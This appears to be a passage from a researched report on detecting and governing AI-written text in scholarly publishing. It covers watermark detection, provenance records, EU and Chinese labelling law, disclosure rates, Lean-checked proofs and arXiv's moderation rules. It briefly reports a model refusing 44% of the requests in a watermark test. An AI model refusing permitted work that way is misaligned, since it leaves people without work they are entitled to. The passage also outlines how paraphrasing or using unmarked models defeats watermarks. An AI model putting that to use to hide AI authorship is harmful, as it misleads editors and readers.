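Light editing usually leaves enough marked tokens to detect in a long passage, but rewriting usually does not. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a variant of the green-list scheme by having another model paraphrase the marked texts. Detection fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for the other, with a false positive rate of at most 1.1% on paraphrased text. The paraphrases stayed fairly close in meaning to the originals. Translation by a model that doesn't watermark its output also removes the signal.

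Better engineering can't fully solve this. An attacker who can rewrite parts of a text and judge whether each new version is as good as the last can keep the good versions and repeat the process. This gradually replaces the tokens that the key selected, without reducing quality. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept in *Watermarking* that no strong watermark can withstand this attack. They propose that companies certify how well a mark works before release and recalibrate the detector afterwards, without promising that the mark will survive every attack.

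A much simpler way to avoid a watermark is to use a model without one. Anyone who runs a downloadable model controls how it selects tokens and can leave the watermark out. Each company that marks text also has its own key, so Anthropic's test, for instance, cannot show whether another company's model wrote a passage. An institution would have to query every provider's detector, and negative results from all of them would still not rule out a model without a watermark.

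A positive result also has limits, because a watermark shows who chose the words but little about who had the ideas. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and Claude translates it, the English version carries a full mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that even cleaning up a human draft could stamp it as AI. That is unlikely for plain proofreading, because the mark can attach only to the few words Claude changes. But Anthropic concedes that its test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, a distinction an editor needs under a policy that allows language editing but forbids drafting.

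In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones such as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain sampling settings. Few people could check for the mark, because the detector was in private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and similar bodies, plus some companies with their own legal duties. A university could apply for access, but a student it accused probably could not. Nemecek and colleagues object that the vendor calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results.

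Outsiders can't easily confirm that a watermark is present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published method on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked. The method has a model complete a sentence with one of four words and checks whether its preferences shift with the text just before the choice. It detected no watermark in ten initial configurations. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked if the same preceding tokens have occurred before. If Claude's version also counts occurrences in the user's prompt, copying a sentence from the prompt would leave the tested word unmarked.

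A redesigned test had the model write out a 40-digit number before choosing a word. Fable's preferences now shifted strongly with the last digit, by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not then on Anthropic's list of marked models. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than others. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the result counted as "inconclusive". Anthropic later added one of the comparison models, Sonnet 5, to the list. Sonnet 5's shift then rose from 0.12 to 0.47 on the same prompts, with no refusals. That is good evidence for a watermark, although Haiku 4.5 was also added and still showed almost no shift.

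### What a signed record proves

Files can carry a record that is much harder to forge. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers and photo-editing programs use it. The software that creates an image computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, adds a statement such as "made or processed with Claude", and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file or the statement.

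A valid signature proves that the key's owner made a particular statement about a particular file, but not that the statement is complete or that the picture is accurate. The record will look much the same whether Claude generated a chart from scratch or only converted one that a person drew.

A provenance record is stored alongside the content rather than embedded in it like a watermark, so people often lose it by accident. Taking a screenshot, saving a file again or converting it to another format can remove the record. Suppose 50 of 100 images come from AI systems that sign their files, the other 50 are made without AI and carry no AI record, and 40 of the AI images lose their records before reaching an editor. Of the 90 images the editor sees without a record, 40 are AI-made, so a missing record lowers the probability that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 44%.

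The problem is worse for text, because people copy it out of the file. A company could instead log what its model writes and compare a disputed passage with the log. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content treats logging as a supplement suited to text. According to the law firm PLMJ's summary of the code, logging alone doesn't meet the legal requirements. A log would also have to contain what people asked the model to write, which many would rather keep private.

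### Labelling laws in the EU and China

Europe's AI Act sets different rules for companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-made. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December to comply.

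The marking duty doesn't cover source code, very short strings, or output that passes only between machines, and it doesn't apply when a system merely assists with standard editing. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, although Nemecek and colleagues assume that code falls under the same duty as other output.

Organisations that use AI have narrower duties. They must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as health, politics or the environment. The text needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. Academic peer review counts as review, but spell-checking doesn't. In effect, publishers can choose between a disclosure rule and an accountability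 rule. If the town published the flood report from the first section, it could probably leave off the label once an engineer had checked the analysis and the town had taken responsibility.

Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, started enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the AI Office had not pursued any company as of late August. About 190 organisations have signed the voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to comply. They also commit to offering a detection system that the public can use, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Anthropic's restricted preview is still some way from being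 open to the public.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires many AI services to put a visible notice on text, images, audio and video. Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. A technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect the same day. Caixin Global (2025) reports that DeepSeek, Douyin and other large firms introduced labels to comply, and that text copied from Zhipu AI's chatbot comes with a disclaimer.

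Chinese platforms must then sort what users post. If the metadata identifies a file as synthetic, the platform labels it as synthetic. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the use of AI, the platform warns that the content may be synthetic. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected synthetic content. This third category is as uncertain as AI detectors are, although the only penalty is a label.

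In China, users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels. A provider may supply content without the visible notice if a user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The Chinese system therefore also relies on a person's declaration in some cases.

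### How many people declare

Few authors declare AI use, even where journals require it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use. Many of the other authors had presumably used no AI, or had used it in ways their journal exempts, so the figure doesn't show how many broke the rules. But in a larger set of 5.2 million papers, signs of AI writing grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

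The American Association for Cancer Research asks authors about AI use when they submit, so it could compare use and disclosure more directly. It ran Pangram on its submissions and found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts from 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Naddaf, *Nature*, 2025) reports that fewer than a quarter of the authors who had used AI had disclosed it. Some of the others may have thought they didn't need to disclose using AI to polish their English.

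In Freeman's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, 88% of 1,041 British undergraduates said they had used generative AI for assessed work. *Addressing Student Non-Compliance in AI Use Declarations* (Gonsalves, 2024) reports that up to 74% of students at King's Business School in London failed to make a compulsory declaration of AI use. Their reasons included fear of the consequences, unclear guidance, uneven enforcement and the behaviour of other students. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and some of the London students may have had nothing to declare. Still, most students use AI, and a compulsory form doesn't get all of them to disclose it.

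### The price of honesty

The students' fear is reasonable. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and others. Participants consistently trusted people who disclosed that they had used AI less than people who didn't. It made little difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, or how the person worded it. Participants who liked technology also trusted people who disclosed AI use less, but by a smaller margin.

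In those experiments, a disclosure might have given participants real information about how much effort a person had made. Other researchers have kept the work constant. Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article and varied the statement about AI assistance, along with the author's stated race and gender. Readers rated the article lower when the statement disclosed AI use. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found that disclosure lowered ratings of creative writing by about 6% on average across 16 experiments with some 27,000 participants, and they had little success eliminating the effect.

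This evidence doesn't show how experts would treat a declaration of AI use. Hadan and colleagues (2024), in *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, showed passages to 17 experienced peer reviewers, who struggled to tell which ones AI had improved and judged both kinds similarly. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers were guessing at AI use rather than reading a declaration. A reviewer checking a method may well care less about the label than a reader of short stories does, but that needs testing.

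Even a small penalty for declaring AI use can give students a reason to hide it. Suppose an essay would get 65 marks without a declaration and 62 with one, and a student caught hiding AI use gets zero. Declaring lowers the mark by 3, while hiding AI use lowers it on average by 65 multiplied by the chance of being caught. Hiding it therefore gives a higher expected mark whenever that chance is below 3/65, or about 4.6%. If the university catches one undeclared user in 50, hiding AI use lowers the mark by 1.3 on average.

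Honest users therefore lose trust by following a rule that others ignore. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it, so anyone who expects to be caught is better off declaring it, but most people have little reason to expect that. Heavier punishment would give people more reason to disclose, but it would also fall on those whom a detector has wrongly flagged. Reducing the penalty for honesty may do less harm. A journal could show declarations to the editor and withhold them from reviewers until they have given their verdict, and a university could do the same with markers.

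### Whether writing help needs declaring

In *Disclosing Generative AI Use for Writing Assistance Should Be Voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn, Kaebnick and Holmes (2025) explain that they used to support compulsory disclosure for writing but changed their minds because the original reasons no longer hold. One reason was to stop authors from taking credit for a machine's work, but they think the credit due to a machine for help with writing is insignificant.

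The evidence on penalties strengthens their case. People writing in a second language have more use for a model's help, so they have more to declare and are penalized more often. A declaration that "ChatGPT improved the readability" also gives a reviewer almost nothing to check, and if nearly everyone uses such tools, it doesn't distinguish one author from another.

The argument for compulsory disclosure is much stronger when AI affects the findings. Suppose a researcher has a model sort 10,000 interview answers into categories. Nobody can repeat the work without knowing the model's name and version and the instructions it received, and a reader who knows that the model misreads sarcasm will want to discount some of the results. This information belongs in the methods section for the same reason as the make of a measuring instrument. Readers may also want to know that a model drafted a literature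 review, since models sometimes invent sources, but an editor can check the references even without a disclosure.

Resnik and Hosseini (2025) argue in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* that disclosure should be mandatory only when the use of AI is intentional and substantial, for example when it produces evidence or analysis that supports a study's conclusions. Under this rule, a consultant who used a model to draft a flood analysis would have to declare it, but a hydrologist who used one only to correct the English would not. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a model rearranges an argument and makes it more convincing.

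## Judging an output by its properties

An editor who can't find out how a paper was produced can still check what it contains. A computer can now determine whether a mathematical proof is correct, no matter who or what found it, but most research has no such test. A paper with carefully invented data can pass every check a journal is likely to run, so an institution that doesn't care who wrote the sentences may still need to know where the data came from.

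### The argument for ignoring who wrote it

In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (July 2026), Schuklenk argues that a journal exists to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Schuklenk, a philosopher who has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, points out that reviewers already judge this without knowing who wrote the paper. Under double-anonymised review, journals remove the authors' names because they are irrelevant to the work's merits. Editors also cannot reliably tell who wrote the text, since detectors make mistakes and nobody can verify a declaration.

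Schuklenk wants a guarantor instead of that inquiry, meaning a named person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who faces professional consequences if they aren't. Hiring committees and funders can investigate for themselves who deserves the credit.

Anonymous review supports this argument less than it seems to. It hides who wrote a paper, which stops reviewers from favouring famous people, but it doesn't hide how the researchers produced their findings. A reviewer of a drug trial reads how they recruited patients and measured the results, and would reject a paper that left this out.

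Schuklenk's case against detectors is partly out of date because the best detectors now rarely flag unassisted human writing, but editors still can't use them to determine who had the ideas.

The guarantor is the most useful part of the proposal, because an editor can require one without knowing how the text was produced. But someone can sign, and accept the risk of being wrong, without checking anything. Schuklenk mentions authors who submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week. Checking three manuscripts for ten hours each would take 30 hours a week, and an author who expects errors to go unnoticed has little reason to do it.

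### Publishing machines on merit

In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that philosophy journals should strongly consider any excellent paper, even one that an AI system wrote entirely. They imagine Bob, who wakes to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. They think most people would want a journal to publish it, because how he wrote it has no bearing on whether it is good philosophy. They argue only that journals should consider such papers if AI can write them, not that it can.

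The example works because readers can judge a philosophical argument entirely from what is on the page. Suppose Bob's paper instead reports that a drug cured 60 of 100 patients. If he wrote it in his sleep and can't say who the patients were, no journal should publish it, however good it looks.

Under the Sponsorship Model that Eva and colleagues propose, at least one person must check an AI-written manuscript, vouch for it and submit it openly as AI work. They also want to limit the number of these submissions and suggest four ways to do it. A journal could cap how many it reviews each year, or each philosopher could sponsor only one a year. A journal could also require three or more sponsors per paper, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work to it for a year.

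All four limits apply only to AI submissions, so the journal has to know which papers those are. That brings back an origin rule that depends on submitters' honesty. A philosopher with five AI-written papers can avoid the limit by claiming to have written them. The NIH cap avoids this problem by counting every application.

Eva and colleagues also claim that journals don't strictly need an accountable author, since they would still publish an accepted paper if its author died before it appeared. But that author was alive and accountable when submitting the paper, which is when fear of blame encourages care. The sponsor addresses accountability better than this example does.

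They take seriously the objection that AI papers could crowd people out of journals and leave them without jobs. They reply that philosophers would still teach, discuss and write elsewhere, and that hiring committees would learn to give publications less weight. That may be right in the long run, but they admit that someone with five of the six papers needed for tenure could lose a career while the standards change.

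### Six checks and what they settle

Both proposals rely on someone being able to tell whether a paper is good. The table lists six ways to check this, starting with the most conclusive, which also tend to be the narrowest in scope.

| Check | What it needs | What a pass establishes | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A statement and proof in formal code | The statement follows from the stated assumptions | Very high until recently, now falling fast | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
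| Rerunning code | The data, the program and the right software | The program turns these data into these results | Minutes to days | False data and bad methods |
| Looking up citations | The reference list | The cited works exist | About a minute each | Works that don't support the claim |
| Statistical consistency | The reported numbers | The numbers don't contradict each other | Seconds to minutes | Consistent inventions |
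| Replication | Full methods and new data | A similar result appears again | Often months of work | The reason for any difference |
| Expert review | The paper and a specialist's time | The specialist finds it convincing | Hours to weeks | Errors outside the specialist's knowledge or attention |

Rerunning code can catch a mistyped result, but it repeats any mistake in the program itself. If the program drops every patient who got worse, the rerun will drop them too.

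Looking up citations catches invented references, but doesn't show whether the author borrowed ideas from uncited works. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, criticises publishers' policies for concentrating on models that reproduce text almost word for word. Lin thinks uncredited paraphrase and copying the structure of an argument are more common failures. Software that compares wording won't reliably find either.

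Statistical consistency checks can be simple. Suppose 28 people rate a lesson in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their average as 5.19. A total of 145 points gives an average of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers could produce 5.19. The cause may be only a typing error. The check stops working in larger studies, because with 100 or more people every average to two decimal places is possible.

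Replication is the only check in the table that collects new data. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. When a repeat failed, the original result may have been a fluke, or the repeat may have failed by chance or because the participants differed. A failed replication therefore casts doubt on a finding but doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong.

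### A proof that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time, without any outside force. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller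 scales, then proved that it could be turned into an exact solution.

The claimed Navier-Stokes proof was produced with heavy use of AI and comes with a Lean version. Tao describes the written paper as technically readable but in need of more work. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling it "unpolished and heavily LLM-assisted". A conference with a ban like ICML's in 2023 would have to reject the paper, while one that judged papers by their content could accept the theorem and ask for a better explanation.

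A Lean proof is only as informative as its statement and assumptions. According to Faisal, the roughly 600,000 lines of code for this proof assume that a particular numerical profile exists, and a separate calculation has to supply it. As of the day after the announcement, the pair had published a cryptographic fingerprint of the profile, which prevents anyone from changing it unnoticed, but not yet the profile itself. Lean checks only what follows from the profile, so other people need the file and the calculation to check the profile itself by rerunning code.

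The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. The question about the statement needs people who understand the mathematics.

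That division of labour makes even an unreadable proof checkable. On the same day, Alpöge also released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, made with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. The Riemann Hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so people could check those lines and leave the rest to the computer. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The community expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

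Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person and posted the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Anyone following a rule to prefer human work would have favoured the wrong proof.

### The right theorem and the right explanation

Lean can also confirm a theorem that isn't quite the one people wanted. In September 2026, OpenAI released an earlier proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up, and its Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that it was correct, according to Quanta Magazine. The proof relied on a carefully designed outside force. The official statement of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, allows such a force, but most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no force acting on it, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Three other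 mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never be extended to that case.

Lean couldn't have detected this, because the mismatch was between the problem's official wording, which the Clay Institute set in 2000, and what most experts cared about. Alpöge and Buckmaster's later result matters partly because it removes the force.

The written proof can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They deliberately wrote a faulty proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. Someone who saw only the successful check might assume that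 the written proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The main theorem still stands because Lean checked a complete argument for it, but it didn't check the lemma as printed. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't claim it is wrong.

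They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which a perfectly faithful translation would require. The result covers all possible texts, so someone can still compare one particular paper with its code, as they did.

Formal checking used to take far too long for routine use. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into formal code took 40 hours. Cook supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison doesn't measure how much less work formal checking now takes, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time on a company's computers, not people's working hours. Still, a mathematics journal could now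 reasonably ask for a Lean proof in cases where that would have been absurd a few years ago.

### When the data are invented

Suppose a researcher reports that a breathing exercise reduced anxiety in a trial of 400 hospital patients, but no trial took place. A short program generated the patients' data, gave the treated group a modest improvement and left some answers blank.

The paper passes most of the checks in the table. Its averages agree with each other because the program calculated them from the same file. The analysis code runs and gives the published results, and the references are real. An expert sees a sensible design and a believable effect. Replication might expose the problem, but it would take months, and it could succeed if breathing exercises do help a little.

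Passing a consistency check can count slightly against a paper. Suppose that 2% of submissions have invented data, and that 99% of these pass the check, compared with 90% of honest papers, because honest researchers make typing errors. Among 10,000 submissions, 8,820 honest papers and 198 with invented data pass. About 2.2% of the papers that pass have invented data, up from 2% of all submissions.

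Asking where the data came from is much more informative. The editor could ask the hospital to confirm that the trial happened. If 95% of honest authors and only 10% of dishonest ones could get that confirmation, 9,310 honest papers and 20 invented ones would remain, and the share with invented data would fall to about 0.2%. These figures are made up too, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact size, because a fabricator controls everything in the manuscript but has much less control over a hospital's records.

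A doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a widely praised paper about an AI tool's effect on more than 1,000 scientists at a company's research laboratory. Prominent economists read it and found it convincing. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT didn't publish its review, so outsiders can't tell exactly what was wrong.

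A ban on AI writing wouldn't solve this problem, because someone who invents a trial can write the paper by hand. Honest researchers may also use a model to correct their English. It would be more useful for journals to check where the data came from, which they can do regardless of who wrote the prose. They can require raw files, trial registration before the results are known, and a contact at the institution where the work took place. Schuklenk's guarantor could be responsible for providing all this on request.

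### How reliable reviewers are

For most papers, the main check on content is still the opinion of two or three experts. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference tested how consistent such opinions are by sending 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

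The committees did only somewhat better than chance, and they agreed more often about which papers to reject than about which to accept. The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody had an independent list of the papers that deserved acceptance. Two committees can agree and both be wrong, which is likely if the data are invented and neither committee asks about them.

AI reviewers can be tested more directly, on papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of those errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed, so the 6% figure may understate how often its reports were correct.

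Models have improved greatly since then, and the mathematical examples from autumn 2026 suggest how much. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to look for discrepancies between one lemma in OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. It found the extra derivative and identified the relevant lines in under four minutes. They had told it which lemma to examine, which made the task easier than finding a problem somewhere in 166 pages. The readers who used AI on the 940-page draft had a harder task. Neither case gives an error rate, and success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where the evidence lies outside the paper.

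An AI reviewer can examine every equation and reference without tiring, so it is a good addition to a human reviewer. Replacing the human reviewer is riskier, partly because models can favour their own outputs. An AI reviewer also cannot tell from a manuscript alone whether the patients in a study existed.

### When everyone writes well

Reviewers short of time have often used clear, confident prose as a sign of careful work. This made some sense when writing well took effort and knowledge of the subject. Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and 80% of the sound papers are well written, compared with 30% of the others. A well-written paper then has a 73% chance of being sound. If a model polishes nearly everything, so that 95% of both groups are well written, the chance falls to 50%, and good prose no longer helps the reviewer identify sound papers.

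The effect may already be stronger than that. Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, analysed more than two million papers posted online between 2018 and mid-2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal later if they showed no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they did. One plausible explanation is that authors with weaker results relied more on a model to make them sound impressive. However, publication is an imperfect measure of quality, and the researchers had to infer AI use from the text.

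Editors have to stop treating good writing as evidence about the research, but they shouldn't mark it down, because it still helps readers.

Other signs of quality can fail in the same way once authors, or the models they use, learn what reviewers reward. A long reference list, a tidy table and a thoughtful paragraph on limitations used to take some work, but a model can now produce them in seconds. A model trained to satisfy reviewers might learn to do better research, or just to write more persuasively about bad research. A Lean check is much more reliable. Unless the kernel has a bug, a model can pass only by proving the formal statement, so a model that gets better at passing also gets better at proving theorems.

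## Scientific publishing when submissions outrun reviewers

A publisher can judge papers by their content only if someone has time to read them. The number of papers it can examine properly in a given time depends mostly on how many specialists volunteer. AI has made papers much quicker to write but not much quicker to check. The editorial *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026) points out that reviewers could once recognize many bad papers by their prose and dismiss them quickly. Reviewers have now lost that shortcut.

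Suppose a publisher can check 1,000 papers a month. If 1,000 arrive and 400 are good, its reviewers can read everything and find all 400. Then authors start using AI, and 3,000 papers arrive in a month, of which 500 are good. If the reviewers pick 1,000 of them at random, they will find about 167 good ones (1,000 × 500/3,000), fewer than half as many as before, even though more good papers were submitted.

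Real editors screen papers first. If a quick look lets them discard half of the 2,500 weak papers while losing only 10% of the good ones, 1,700 papers remain, including 450 good ones. Checking 1,000 of those finds about 265 good ones, which is more than 167 but still well below 400. The publisher could also let the queue grow or have reviewers read less carefully. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, describes the same choice between longer delays and lower standards.

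### More papers at one journal

In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues on the AI task force of the journal *Organization Science* ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 papers submitted to the journal since January 2021. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023, and papers with AI-written text accounted for nearly all of the growth. ChatGPT was already available for the last year of the earlier period, so the comparison may understate the change.

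The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. A higher Pangram score means more signs of AI writing in the abstract.

| Pangram score | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably didn't know which papers AI had written, so they were applying a content rule. If they had instead used an origin rule and rejected every paper scoring over 70% without reading it, they would have had 10% fewer papers to handle and lost 15 of the 485 that they invited authors to revise. Rejecting a random 10% would have lost about 49. A high score is therefore some evidence of lower quality, but the rule would have been unfair to those 15 papers' authors, and the editors would still have had more than 4,200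 papers to handle.

AI may not have made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, they no longer found a significant link between AI use and rejection. Authors who rely heavily on AI may tend to submit weaker papers anyway, but a comparison limited to repeat submitters could also miss a modest effect.

The abstracts also became harder to read. The average Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. The score is a crude measure of writing and doesn't measure the research. AI-heavy abstracts did better on some other measures, with less hedging and more specific detail.

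Universities' incentives seem to matter too. Many business schools reward publication in a list of 24 journals that includes *Organization Science*. The task force identified 48 schools whose output in those journals had risen sharply after the list appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 whose output had not. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions rose more at the first group. The researchers admit that the measure is indirect, but the result suggests that some authors use AI to produce more papers because their employers count papers. A disclosure rule doesn't change that incentive or reduce the number of submissions. The task force also rejects bans on AI as unrealistic and harmful to research.

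### Four new rules at arXiv

arXiv is a server where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. According to its *Volunteer Moderators* page, hundreds of specialists check that submissions are in the right subject area and likely to interest researchers. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it.

Even this quick check has become hard to sustain. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Over about a year, arXiv introduced four measures, listed in Gault's (2026) report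 on the last one.

| Date | Rule | What arXiv looks at | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers need prior peer review | The kind of paper | Content rule that other institutions apply |
| January 2026 | An academic email address alone no longer qualifies a new submitter | The submitter's standing | Check on the person |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for unchecked AI output | Visible errors | Accountability rule |
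| October 2026 | Two submissions a month for everyone | The number of submissions | Neither origin nor content |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced arXiv's October 2025 rule, which applies to surveys of existing research and to papers that argue for a position. Neither kind needs new experiments, so a model can quickly produce a passable paper. Whether or not they used AI, authors must now show that a journal or conference has accepted the paper. The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject it without that proof. The rule saves arXiv's moderators time by relying on reviewers elsewhere, many of whom are also overloaded.

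Until January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough to qualify a new author to submit to arXiv. Under the criteria on arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, a mathematician now qualifies automatically only if they have an institutional address and have also claimed an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. Other newcomers need an established author in their field to vouch for them. arXiv doesn't expect that person to read the paper in detail, so the check takes little time. It makes throwaway accounts less useful, but it also makes submitting harder for newcomers without contacts, and it doesn't stop an established author from submitting ten papers a month.

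### A ban for visible errors

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check, according to the announcement as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Dietterich's examples were references to works that don't exist and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in "the real numbers from your experiments". After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in a number of cases and typically ends after three papers.

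The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm a moderator's finding before arXiv imposes the ban, and that authors can appeal. arXiv doesn't have to work out how much of the paper a model wrote. An author could have a model write every sentence and avoid the ban by reading the result and removing the mistakes. Someone who invented all the data would also avoid it if the references were real and no chatbot remarks remained.

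A leftover chatbot remark is very strong evidence that nobody checked the text. A reference that no one can find is weaker evidence, because people also garble titles and databases are incomplete. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, allowed for this when measuring how many references AI had made up. They searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers hosted on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT existed, so they used that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess.

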